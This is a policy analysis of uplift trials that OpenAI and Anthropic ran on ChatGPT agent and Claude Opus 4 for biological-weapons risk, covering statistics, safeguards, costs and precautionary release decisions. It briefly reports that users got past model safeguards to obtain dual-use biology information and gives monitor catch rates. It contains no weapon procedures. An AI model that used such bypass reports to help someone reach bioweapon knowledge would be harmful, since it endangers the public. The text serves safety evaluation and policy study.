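The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent could only guess how much it would help a beginner. OpenAI also tested this directly by having people from outside biology answer difficult questions with and without the agent. On average, the agent helped them little or not at all. OpenAI still treated the model as High, and it had no good reason to change that because of the test. The participants probably used a version with protections switched on, but the High threshold concerns what the model could do without them.

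### How OpenAI ran the test

The test had two waves. OpenAI first checked its methods in a pilot with experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety. For the second wave, a vendor supplied contractors with backgrounds in STEM fields other than biology. They played a malicious novice who wants to create a biological hazard but has no experience with the information, actions or tools needed. OpenAI did not say whether the published scores include the pilot.

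Participants spent at least a day getting familiar with ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, one about a toxin and one about a bacterium. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and could use the agent for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, scored with a rubric that gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

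Forty-eight people took the toxin quiz with the agent and 48 took the bacterium quiz without it. These were presumably the same people, and the rest did the reverse. But 38 people have a score for the toxin quiz without the agent, and only 33 for the bacterium quiz with it. OpenAI did not explain the difference. If five people gave up on the bacterium quiz because the agent wasn't helping them, the remaining scores make it look more helpful than it was.

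OpenAI also did not report whether it assigned people to the groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used the agent. It called the quiz with the agent the "second" one, which may mean that everyone took it last. In that case, practice would have raised the scores with the agent and tiredness would have lowered them.

The control group may also have seen AI output, because search engines now show AI-written summaries. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had their control participants search in a mode that hides these summaries. OpenAI did not mention doing this.

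### What the scores rule out

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference | OpenAI's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.95 |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 points | 0.99 |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI explained its "±" figures, which are 95% confidence intervals. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

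d = (average with the agent − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

OpenAI chose a d of 0.6 as its benchmark for a large effect. At that size, the average person with the agent would do better than about 73% of those without it. Researchers often call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so OpenAI's benchmark was fairly modest.

OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6. The p-value for the toxin quiz was 0.95, which means that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, about 95% of such trials would have shown a bigger gain than this one did. For the bacterium quiz, the figure was 99%. Gains this small would be unusual if the agent had a large effect.

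However, OpenAI drew this conclusion because the tests were "non-significant", which is not a good reason. A gain of about 14 points on the toxin quiz would have matched the benchmark, a d of 0.6, but with a p-value of 0.5 it would also have been non-significant. The group with the agent would have needed a lead of about 22 points for a significant result. If the true effect was 0.6, the test would have produced a significant result only about one time in twenty.

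In 2024, OpenAI worried that missing a real danger might be worse than a false alarm. In a test designed around that worry, the null hypothesis would be that the effect is large. The p-values would be about 0.05 for the toxin quiz and 0.01 for the bacterium quiz, so OpenAI's conclusion is borderline for the toxin quiz and well supported for the bacterium quiz.

OpenAI did not publish the observed values of d, but its averages, intervals and group sizes are enough to estimate them. For the toxin quiz, the steps are:

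1. Dividing the "±" figures by 1.96 gives the standard errors, which are 4.3 ÷ 1.96 = 2.2 points without the agent and 7.9 ÷ 1.96 = 4.0 points with it.
2. Multiplying each by the square root of the group size gives the standard deviation of individual scores, which is 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it.
3. Averaging the squares of these two figures, weighted by group size, and taking the square root gives a combined standard deviation of 22.7 points.
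4. The difference of 5.8 points divided by 22.7 gives a d of about 0.26.
5. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(1/38 + 1/48) = 0.43, so the 95% range runs from about −0.2 to 0.7.

The same steps for the bacterium quiz give a d of about −0.03, with a range from −0.5 to 0.4. These estimates imply p-values of 0.94 and just over 0.99, very close to OpenAI's, so the company probably used a similar method.

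Neither quiz shows that the agent had no effect. Both ranges include zero, but they also include a d of 0.3, and the range for the toxin quiz even includes OpenAI's benchmark. The threshold requires "meaningful" help, and OpenAI never said how large a d would count as meaningful.

The estimates assume that the groups were comparable and that scores varied about equally with and without the agent. The second assumption is doubtful for the toxin quiz, where scores with the agent were twice as spread out as scores without it. Dividing by the control group's standard deviation alone would give a d of 0.43 and put the top of the range above 1.

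The wider spread could be important in itself. If the toxin scores followed a bell curve, about 24% of people with the agent scored above 70%, compared with 3% of those without it. A small average gain could then include a large gain for a minority, which should matter more than the average to someone worried about rare attackers. But the 48 people who had the agent for this quiz seem to have varied almost as much on the bacterium quiz, which they took without it, so they may just have been a more mixed group.

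Combining the quizzes addresses the other assumption, that the groups were equally able. If one group was better at biology, the agent would have looked more helpful on one quiz and less helpful on the other, and averaging the two differences would cancel this out. That average is about 2.5 points, with a margin of error of at most about 8 points if the people in each group really were the same. A d of 0.6 would be about 15 points. Together, the quizzes are fairly good evidence that access to this version of the agent did not raise average scores by a large amount in an hour.

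### Which version did the novices use?

The novices used what OpenAI called "a pre-deployment version of the product web interface", but the system card does not specify which protections were active. OpenAI used the same phrase for the version that the sixteen red-teamers with doctorates attacked, which had safety training and early versions of the systems that monitor and block dangerous answers. The novices therefore probably faced similar protections. But SecureBio's staff reached a helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT platform, so an interface can look like the product without having all its safeguards.

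The way OpenAI reported the result also suggests that safeguards were on during the test. OpenAI presented the test with its safeguard tests rather than in its overview of capability evaluations, and said it gave "some additional reassurance" that novices could not readily get dangerous information or help from the agent.

To answer the quizzes, novices needed the kind of help that the model's safeguards were meant to block. If the safeguards were on, they could have kept novices' scores flat even if the model could otherwise have answered every question. On a test set resembling risky requests from real users, training alone produced a safe response 96.9% of the time. A separate monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

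OpenAI did not report how often the agent refused or the monitor blocked an answer, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the agent answered most questions freely and novices still gained nothing, the result would be some evidence of limited capability. If it refused most of them, the result would show that the safeguards worked on novices but would reveal almost nothing about the model's capability.

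OpenAI classifies a model by what it can do without safeguards. In her posts at the launch, OpenAI's Keren Gu said the company judges High capability "before any safety controls" (quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*). Axios reported that OpenAI had also warned in June that it expected its models to give novices dangerous abilities if it added no mitigations.

The test could reveal a problem more easily than it could rule one out. If novices had scored far higher with the protected product, OpenAI would have learned that the model could give useful help and that the safeguards failed to block it. A flat result has at least two explanations: the safeguards blocked useful help, or the model had none to give. Only the second would put the model below High.

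The result is still relevant to OpenAI's argument for releasing the agent. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, the release was the first time OpenAI claimed that a system was safe because of its safeguards rather than just because it lacked dangerous capabilities. Testing such a claim with novices as well as skilled attackers makes sense. But the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case, according to the post, was that users could not persistently bypass the safeguards, and an hour-long quiz with novices provides little evidence about that.

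OpenAI nevertheless cited the test as evidence about persistent users, who might collect increasingly detailed information or combine harmless-looking pieces from many sessions. It judged this risk low, "as demonstrated by our novice uplift safeguard test". The test was too limited to demonstrate this. Participants had only one hour-long quiz with the agent, which gave them little opportunity to build up information in this way, while OpenAI's own analysis assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months. The statistical test also showed only that a large effect was unlikely.

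### Two trials with different results

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had found an uplift ratio of 2.53. OpenAI's averages give ratios of 1.13 for the toxin quiz and 0.98 for the bacterium quiz.

| | Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI's test of ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model variant | Safeguards removed | Pre-release product, with protections not fully specified |
| Task length | Up to two days for one plan | 60 minutes for each quiz |
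| Sample | 8–10 people in each group | 33–48 people in each group |
| Outcome | Quality of a complete plan: 25% without the model, 63% with it | Quality of 10–15 separate answers: a gain of 5.8 points on one quiz and a loss of 0.9 on the other |
| Use in the decision | Evidence that the model might have reached the threshold | Evidence that the safeguards were sufficient |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Using the method applied earlier to Anthropic's ratio, the 95% ranges for both of OpenAI's ratios end at about 1.4, while the range for Opus 4 starts at 1.4 or 1.8, depending on what "±" means. The gain with Opus 4 was roughly 2 or 3 in Cohen's d.

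Both results could still be true of a single model. Suppose a model more than doubles novices' scores when it answers everything, but its safeguards block nearly all of the useful answers. A trial like Anthropic's would find a ratio of about 2.5, and one like OpenAI's would find a ratio near 1. The developer would be right to classify the model as dangerous and also right to think that its product gave novices little help. The companies also tested different models, so even identical trials could have given different results.

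Time could also explain part of the gap. With 10 to 15 questions in an hour, OpenAI's participants had four to six minutes for each answer, including writing time. ChatGPT agent is best at long searches across many sources, and one early user quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* called it "slow, slow, slow". A participant might have had to move on before the agent finished. Anthropic's participants could ask Claude for a long piece of research, read it, and come back with better questions.

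The tasks also called for different kinds of help. Someone writing a plan has to put many steps in order, and a model can help with the structure even when it gets details wrong. A quiz already divides the problem into questions, so the novice doesn't need help deciding what to ask. This also makes a quiz easier without a model, which may be one reason OpenAI's control groups averaged 45% and 38%, while Anthropic's averaged 25%. If scores stop at 100%, the agent could not have raised the average toxin quiz score by more than a factor of 2.2, which is less than the increase Anthropic found.

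In a contrasting trial, Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which belongs to the same family as ChatGPT agent. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with the models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards.

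This makes it less likely that OpenAI's participants gained so little because the model lacked useful information. The short time and the agent's stricter protections are more plausible causes. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhang and colleagues relied heavily on questions where participants picked correct statements from a list. A model's answer is easier to turn into points on such questions than in a long written response. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and short written questions.

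Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. An uplift trial should reflect poor use of a model, since real novices may use it poorly too. But people improve with practice, and OpenAI's participants may have had only a day of it, so the test can't show what the persistent novices who worried OpenAI's experts would achieve.

### What OpenAI could have tested instead

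Even without the protections, the quizzes would not have been a good test of the High threshold, because they measured knowledge, while the threshold is about enabling someone to create a threat. OpenAI's Boaz Barak argued that security against biological threats depends heavily on the scarcity of "knowledge and lab skills" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025)). A written quiz directly tests only knowledge. The topics were also an odd fit, because OpenAI had worked out its most detailed attack scenario for a respiratory virus but then asked about a toxin and a bacterium.

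The participants may not have fit the definition of a novice in OpenAI's threshold, which assumes relevant background that a physicist or an engineer may lack. Someone with a year or two of university biology might have asked the agent better questions and noticed more of its mistakes.

OpenAI could have added a third group that used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, as it had in its 2024 study of GPT-4o. It could then have used the quizzes to measure how much the unrestricted agent helped novices and how much of that help the protections removed. OpenAI would still have had to decide how large a gain counts as meaningful, preferably before it saw the scores.

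## How did the cost and duration of trials shape the evidence?

OpenAI would have learned more about ChatGPT agent from another group of novices, and Anthropic would have learned more about Claude Opus 4 from larger groups. Neither company said that cost or lack of time had prevented this. But both described human or expert testing as harder or slower to run than automated tests, and they were releasing major models every few months. Time probably limited the trials more than money did, although it doesn't explain all of the companies' choices.

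### What Anthropic said about time

Anthropic called rule-in evaluations, which include uplift trials, "much harder and more complex to execute". It also wrote in its account of the ASL-3 safeguards that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status".

Anthropic did not say why its trial of Claude Sonnet 4 used an earlier version of the model, but the likely reason is that the trial had to start before training had finished. Anthropic generally repeated its evaluations on several snapshots, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, and gave its decision-makers the scores from every snapshot. A set of questions is easy to rerun on a new snapshot, but rerunning a trial requires new participants, because people who have already written a plan have learned from it. A trial therefore tends to measure whichever version was ready when it began.

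### Fast tests for every model, slow tests on request

OpenAI's rules account for this difference in speed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Experts then check whether these tests measure the right things, using slower "deep dives".

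The framework doesn't require an uplift trial for any model. OpenAI's examples of deep dives include expert red-teaming, consultations with experts, and "resource-intensive" outside evaluations such as laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for these or anything else it wants. If a model stays below the warning scores on the automated tests, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. OpenAI also wrote of "periodic deeper dives" but set no interval for them.

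The first model released under these rules was o3, in April 2025. OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed the test results and found that o3 was below the High threshold. Epoch AI counted four biology evaluations in o3's system card, none of which was an uplift trial.

ChatGPT agent's results suggest that automated tests miss some important capabilities, which weakens the argument for running the slow tests only on models that the automated ones flag. The model scored close to o3 on OpenAI's question sets, but outside specialists found that it could handle a chain of connected tasks better. A model could also become much better at guiding beginners without knowing any more biology, and question sets might not detect the change. The framework lets the group ask for a deep dive in such a case, but someone first has to suspect that one is necessary.

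### A few months between models

The table shows how long people spent on each kind of test. The Los Alamos pilot was a small laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The centre reported the trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

| Test | Time spent by each expert or participant | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert sessions | 3–5 hours | Survey |
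| Anthropic's expert red-teaming | Up to three days | Detailed report |
| OpenAI's quizzes for novices | At least a day to get familiar with the agent, then two hours of quizzes | Pilot, recruitment, grading |
| Anthropic's written plans | Up to two days | Recruitment, grading by specialists |
| Los Alamos pilot | About three days per attempt, with up to two attempts | Design, ethics review, supervision, laboratory analysis |

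Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4 in May. OpenAI released o3 in April, ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Expert sessions fit easily between releases this close together, but ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it, which spoiled two of SecureBio's question sets.

Neither company said how long its written trial took from recruitment to final scores. A few weeks is a reasonable guess, and a trial of that length can finish before the next release only if it starts well ahead of it, on a version of the model that may still change. A laboratory trial is even harder to finish in time. If OpenAI had started one on o3 in April and needed four months, the results would have arrived in August, when GPT-5 came out and ChatGPT agent was already in use.

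The pilot at Los Alamos shows why trials take months. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure using harmless materials. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Before the trial, a review board for research on people had to approve it, and a technician had to confirm that the procedure worked with the materials provided. Observers then watched the participants for safety. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, as did one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time.

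The task was also too easy, because most people without o1 could eventually finish it with some help from an expert. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 had the same problem. According to the Los Alamos researchers, finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough would take "an immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. They estimated that a whole laboratory trial takes weeks to months, and concluded that nobody could run one for every new release.

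### How many people a trial needs

More participants make a trial slower, but too few make it uninformative. The number needed depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect, measured here in Cohen's d. For two equal groups, the standard approximation is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ d² ≈ 12.4 ÷ d²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

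| People per group | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time (d) | Comparable trial |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2 | Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 |
| 25 | 0.7 | OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, before correcting for multiple comparisons |
| 35 | 0.6 | OpenAI's test of ChatGPT agent, roughly |
| 137 | 0.3 | Neither company's |

According to the *ChatGPT Agent* system card, OpenAI designed its test of ChatGPT agent to detect an effect size (d) of 0.6. Its groups of 33 to 48 people were about the right size for that but too small for a d of 0.3, which would be a gain of about 7 points on the toxin quiz. An ordinary test for any improvement would have missed a real gain of that size about 60% of the time. OpenAI would have needed about three times as many people to detect it reliably.

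With about nine people in each group, Anthropic could reliably detect only very large effects. The gain with Opus 4 was that large, at roughly 2 or 3 in Cohen's d. Sonnet 4's gain was about 0.9 or 1.4, depending on what Anthropic meant by "±", so a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

But Anthropic had to decide whether the uplift ratio was safely below 2.8, which is much harder to establish than whether Claude helped at all. If the true ratio for Opus 4 was the 2.53 that Anthropic measured, Anthropic would have needed about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it was below 2.8 with the same one-sided test. That assumes "±" is a standard deviation; if it is a 95% interval, the number rises to about 440. For a model with a true ratio of 1.53, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 7 to 15 people per group would have been enough, assuming that scores were similarly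 spread out.

This may be part of what Anthropic meant when it said that a model's status takes longer to determine near a threshold. A group size that works well for a clearly weaker model is far too small for one just under the threshold, and the developer doesn't know in advance which kind of model it has. Anthropic could have improved its estimate more cheaply by enlarging only the control group, where most of the uncertainty came from. If "±" is a standard deviation, having 36 people in that group and nine with Opus 4 would have narrowed the 95% range for the ratio from 1.8–3.6 to about 2.0–3.1, which still includes 2.8.

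The Los Alamos researchers doubt that this kind of calculation makes sense for uplift trials, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where participants go wrong and how they use the model. For a rough group size, they suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the trial needs about 100 people with the model, a size they link to detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

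Detailed observation can reveal things that an average score doesn't show, such as whether a novice notices a model's mistakes. The researchers also justify their approach by arguing that uplift studies don't currently have to produce a single yes-or-no answer. Anthropic did need one, because it had to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards for each model. Observation could have helped explain the scores, but Anthropic would still have needed some estimate of how large the uplift was.

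### What a trial costs

We found no published costs for uplift trials or expert panels from developers, outside evaluators or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. We can roughly estimate one part of the cost, participants' time, from the number of participants and the hours they worked.

Participants' pay would have been a small expense for companies that spend far more on training a model. At $100 an hour, probably a generous rate for a novice, Anthropic's trial would have cost $48,000 in pay if it had 30 participants who each worked two eight-hour days. A trial of the same length with two groups of 190 would have cost about $610,000. Even at $500 an hour, OpenAI would have paid its seven biosecurity experts at most $17,500 for their time with ChatGPT agent. These estimates leave out staff, graders and recruitment.

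Grading is harder to scale up. Two groups of 190 would produce 380 plans, and only specialists could grade them. If each plan took two hours, five full-time graders would need almost four weeks. That is a large part of the time between two releases, and the graders could not do other biosecurity work in the meantime.

A larger trial also creates a security problem, because each additional participant in a trial like Anthropic's spends two days planning a weapon with an unrestricted model. OpenAI wanted as few participants as possible in 2024 for a similar reason. A developer can screen and supervise participants, but this makes the trial longer and more expensive, and participants still remember what they learned.

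OpenAI apparently gave its novices only the protected version of ChatGPT agent, more likely because it wanted to test its safeguards than because of cost. It had already recruited more than 80 people, and giving some of them a helpful-only version would have taken little extra time, although it would have increased the security risk.

Cost is a bigger constraint on laboratory trials, which need equipment, materials and constant supervision. Epoch AI wrote that, given the costs, it was unsurprising that developers' published tests had not included them. One solution is to share the expense. *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Frontier Model Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The post calls the study one of the most comprehensive of its kind in duration and number of participants. Anthropic also co-sponsored the study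 and was still awaiting the results in September 2025.

### Trials at fixed intervals

Epoch AI suggested running detailed laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for every new model. It thought these could provide much stronger evidence than existing tests, though they might overstate the danger if the task was too simple or the laboratory came ready equipped. They might also understate it, because a real attacker would have more time and determination.

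One objection to uplift trials is that the model tested will be out of date by the time the results appear. The Los Alamos researchers reported their pilot in December 2025, a year after OpenAI released the full version of o1 and four months after it released GPT-5. They warned that even a change in a product's interface could increase or reduce uplift. A large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had no published results until 2026. Anthropic's uplift ratio jumped between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, which were released only three months apart.

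The objection is stronger when a trial finds that a model gives novices no dangerous help, because the next model might. A finding that an old model does give such help remains useful, because newer models without safeguards can probably give it too. Periodic trials are therefore better suited to showing that models have crossed a threshold than to clearing new ones for release. They could be a good way to run the rule-in tests that Anthropic found so hard to fit into its work on each model.

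The Los Alamos researchers also propose using large trials to improve the cheap tests. A group of organisations would run one or more large studies, identify exactly where AI helped people, and recreate those moments in text, images, audio or video. Developers could then test every new model on the same problems. In early sessions at Los Alamos, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A test could show a new model pictures of laboratory equipment and check whether its instructions match the equipment shown.

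Such a test would be useful only if its scores rose and fell with uplift in people, and they might not. For example, Claude Opus 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's knowledge questions, but it did better on the automated virology tasks. Without the trial, nobody could have known which of these tests better predicted what novices could do, and more trials would be needed to find out whether the virology tasks remain a good predictor for later models.

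Developers could also schedule trials by progress instead of by date. Epoch AI noted that Google DeepMind once aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computation behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A rule like this would respond to a sudden jump in ability that a six-month schedule might miss. But a laboratory trial can take months however it is scheduled, so a developer would still have to decide how to release some new models before the results arrived.

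## Why did both companies act before the threshold was shown to be crossed?

Both companies had to decide on a release before any trial could settle how dangerous the model was, and each argued that it did not need to wait. Anthropic relied on its policy, which placed the burden on showing that a model was safe, and OpenAI relied on a trend of small improvements in its models. Both arguments depend on the assumption that missing a real danger would be far worse than adding safeguards to a harmless model. Acting was also easier because the safeguards were nearly ready.

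### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's reasoning has four premises:

1. A model can stay under ASL-2 only if Anthropic shows that it is sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold.
2. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4.
3. The policy allows Anthropic to release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs.
4. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready, and Anthropic could remove them later if they proved unnecessary.

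The first two premises together were enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic didn't need permission to be cautious. But in its announcement, Anthropic described the higher standard both as a requirement in such cases and as something the policy "allows".

The order of events probably explains this. Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it presumably had no final results for Opus 4 and could rely only on the third premise. It gave two reasons for deciding so early, neither of which depends on how dangerous Opus 4 turned out to be. It wanted to be able to apply the protections before a model required them, and it expected to need several rounds of improvement.

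Whether the safeguards were voluntary or required matters if Anthropic wants to remove them. According to the announcement, it may do so if it concludes that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy is stricter and requires the model to be far below the threshold. Taken literally, the announcement would let Anthropic remove safeguards from a model just under the threshold, which it could not have released without them. This is probably loose wording, but a company that wanted to drop the safeguards could use it as a justification.

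Anthropic could have tried to overturn the second premise with a larger trial, but that would have been hard to fit into its own timetable. Its policy says the company should "ideally" finish testing and make its decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, by Anthropic's definition, than the last one it fully tested.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that if the company was unsure whether it could rule out helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, it wanted to "bias towards caution". He said Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim to know that it was risky. He justified the caution by the scale of the possible harm, saying that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID had killed millions.

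This argument does not depend on an attack being likely. In September 2025, Anthropic classed AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios. It also acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

### Preparing the safeguards early

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on generated examples of prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to an attack, and clearly acceptable uses. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data make it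 harder to copy the weights unnoticed.

Anthropic had therefore already paid much of the cost of building these protections when it released Opus 4. It still had to pay for extra computing, a cost it called moderate, and accept that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests. It also had a commercial reason to prepare early, because its policy would have restricted the release of a model that needed safeguards Anthropic did not have. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told TIME earlier that month, and said the company was trying to be "proactively prepared".

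By June 2025, OpenAI had similarly put initial versions of its safeguards on several models, including o3, that it still placed below High. It used this experience to improve the automated systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled flagged conversations.

### OpenAI's argument from small steps

OpenAI judged that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was slightly better. It wrote in the system card that each recent gain might look minor on its own, but that several together could move a model across the threshold. It therefore treated the launch as High.

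Small improvements between releases deserve attention because they can add up without being detected. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the threshold is 100 points, the February model is at 96, and each release adds 2 points. If tests can detect only differences of 5 points or more, no release will look significantly better than the one before it, but the second release after February will still reach the threshold.

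The argument shows only that the model might have crossed the threshold. To justify safeguards, OpenAI also had to assume that this possibility was reason enough to act. Its framework has no such rule for inconclusive results, but in June OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It also wrote in a footnote to the framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. By this reasoning, the lack of a known AI-assisted attack was no reason to delay.

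Some of OpenAI's staff made stronger claims. According to Nolan, Boaz Barak wrote that the risk was "very real", and that it was "definitely not true today" that models only provide what a search could find. OpenAI's published evidence only partly supports this. Its one controlled comparison with ordinary search found little or no average gain for novices, probably because they used the protected product, and its experts had no control group. Barak's claim that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive mitigations is easier to defend, because it could be true even if the model later turned out to be below High.

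### Why was o3 not High?

OpenAI's argument applies to o3 almost as well as to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI placed o3 below High in April, two months after calling its models "on the cusp". AI Lab Watch objected in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had never explained that decision. If a small improvement was enough to justify precaution in July, it is unclear why the improvements up to April were not enough.

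OpenAI had also sounded more certain in April, when it wrote in its framework that its tests had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology. Three months later it said only that it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, which was just slightly better. OpenAI did not say whether it had learned something about its tests in between or changed how much doubt it was willing to accept.

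The practical difference between o3 and ChatGPT agent may have been smaller than their labels suggest, because o3 already had early versions of the safeguards. But OpenAI had not committed to making those versions good enough for a High model, which must have "robust and effective" protections before release. If ChatGPT agent could combine many sources and handle a chain of tasks in a way that o3 could not, that would be a good reason to treat them differently. But OpenAI described the improvement as incremental, not as a new kind of ability.

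A more general defence is that any line drawn through gradual progress will separate two similar models. If OpenAI had started with o3, critics could have asked why it had not started with deep research. This explains why the choice looks arbitrary, but OpenAI could still have described its evidence for placing o3 below the line. Under a rule like Anthropic's, it would have had to show that o3 was sufficiently far below the threshold. That would have been very difficult, because o3 succeeded models that OpenAI had called "on the cusp".

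### A limit or a trend

Anthropic acted on a measured result close to a published limit and on expert findings, while OpenAI acted mainly on accumulated progress. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day under different safeguards, a distinction that a measurement can support but an argument from general progress could hardly have justified.

A measured result is also easier to overturn. If a much larger trial had put Opus 4's uplift ratio at 1.4, Anthropic would have had to reconsider the main number behind its decision. It is harder to say what would have changed OpenAI's mind. One low score for ChatGPT agent would not have undone the earlier gains, so OpenAI would have had to conclude that its models had never been close to the threshold.

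But a trend drawn from many tests depends less on any one result. Anthropic's trial was small, so chance could have produced a reassuringly low uplift ratio for a dangerous model. A trend can still be misleading if all the tests measure the wrong thing.

Trends in model capability are probably most useful for deciding when to build safeguards, and test results for deciding which models need them. Anthropic roughly followed this approach. It began preparing because models were improving quickly, then used test results to distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. OpenAI also prepared because of a trend. It told Axios in June that it expected upcoming models to reach High, though it didn't say when the first would launch. But it then used much the same trend to classify ChatGPT agent.

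### When is another trial worth running?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 20% chance its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model with ordinary protections would cause 1,000 units of harm on average. Stronger safeguards that already exist would prevent 90% of that harm, and their drawbacks, including the inconvenience to honest scientists, would amount to 10 units.

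The expected costs are:

- without the safeguards: 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units
- with the safeguards: 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 units

The company should use the safeguards unless the chance of danger is below about 1.1%, the point at which the two costs are equal.

The company could first run a trial that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the trial raises an alarm, the safeguards stay. If it does not, the model might be a dangerous one that the trial missed (0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all cases) or a safe one that it correctly cleared (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%). The chance of danger is then 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%, which is down from 20% but still well above 1.1%. The trial has no value for this decision because the company would keep the safeguards whatever the result.

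A reassuring result could change the choice only if the trial missed fewer than about 3.6% of dangerous models. If it missed 2%, the chance of danger after a reassuring result would be about 0.6%, and the company could drop the safeguards. But the safeguards are cheap, so the trial would save less than 3 units on average. If the trial's expense or delay outweighed that saving, the company would do better to skip it.

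The first trial becomes useful if the model looks safer to begin with. For example, if the chance of danger is 2%, a reassuring result lowers it to 0.5%, and the company can drop the safeguards. Anthropic had already decided to protect Opus 4, so its trial was probably more useful for Sonnet 4.

If the safeguards were ready and imposed little burden, as in this example, Anthropic needed to be very confident that Sonnet 4 did not need them before releasing it without them. Based on the trial's published numbers, there was up to a 5% chance that Sonnet 4's true ratio exceeded 2.8. A ratio above 2.8 does not mean that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic had other evidence in Sonnet 4's favour. Even so, releasing it without the safeguards makes most sense if Anthropic thought they were more burdensome than they are in this example.

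### Weak evidence and a justified decision

Epoch AI applied similar logic to Opus 4, concluding that the evidence of danger was not strong but that the ASL-3 safeguards were largely justified. These conclusions are compatible because the evidence was weak mainly for lack of informative tests, and the tests did show that the danger was plausible.

Epoch AI considered two reasons to doubt the danger. The first is that an attacker may lack somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire only by working in a laboratory. Written trials cannot test this skill, but Epoch AI noted that expert virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. The second is that an attacker may lack access to a laboratory. Epoch AI noted that many people already have access and that an attacker might not need it. It found some merit in both objections but did not think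 they ruled out the danger. It also suggested that requiring developers to answer them with regular laboratory tests might ask too much.

Whether the evidence justified adding safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic's policy had required proof of danger first, the same evidence would have justified doing nothing. The invented example gives a reason to prefer Anthropic's rule, because even a small chance of a very large harm justifies protections with small downsides. But Epoch AI accepted the decision more readily than the exact process behind it, which it said could be called "rather opaque".

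### Precaution without a finding

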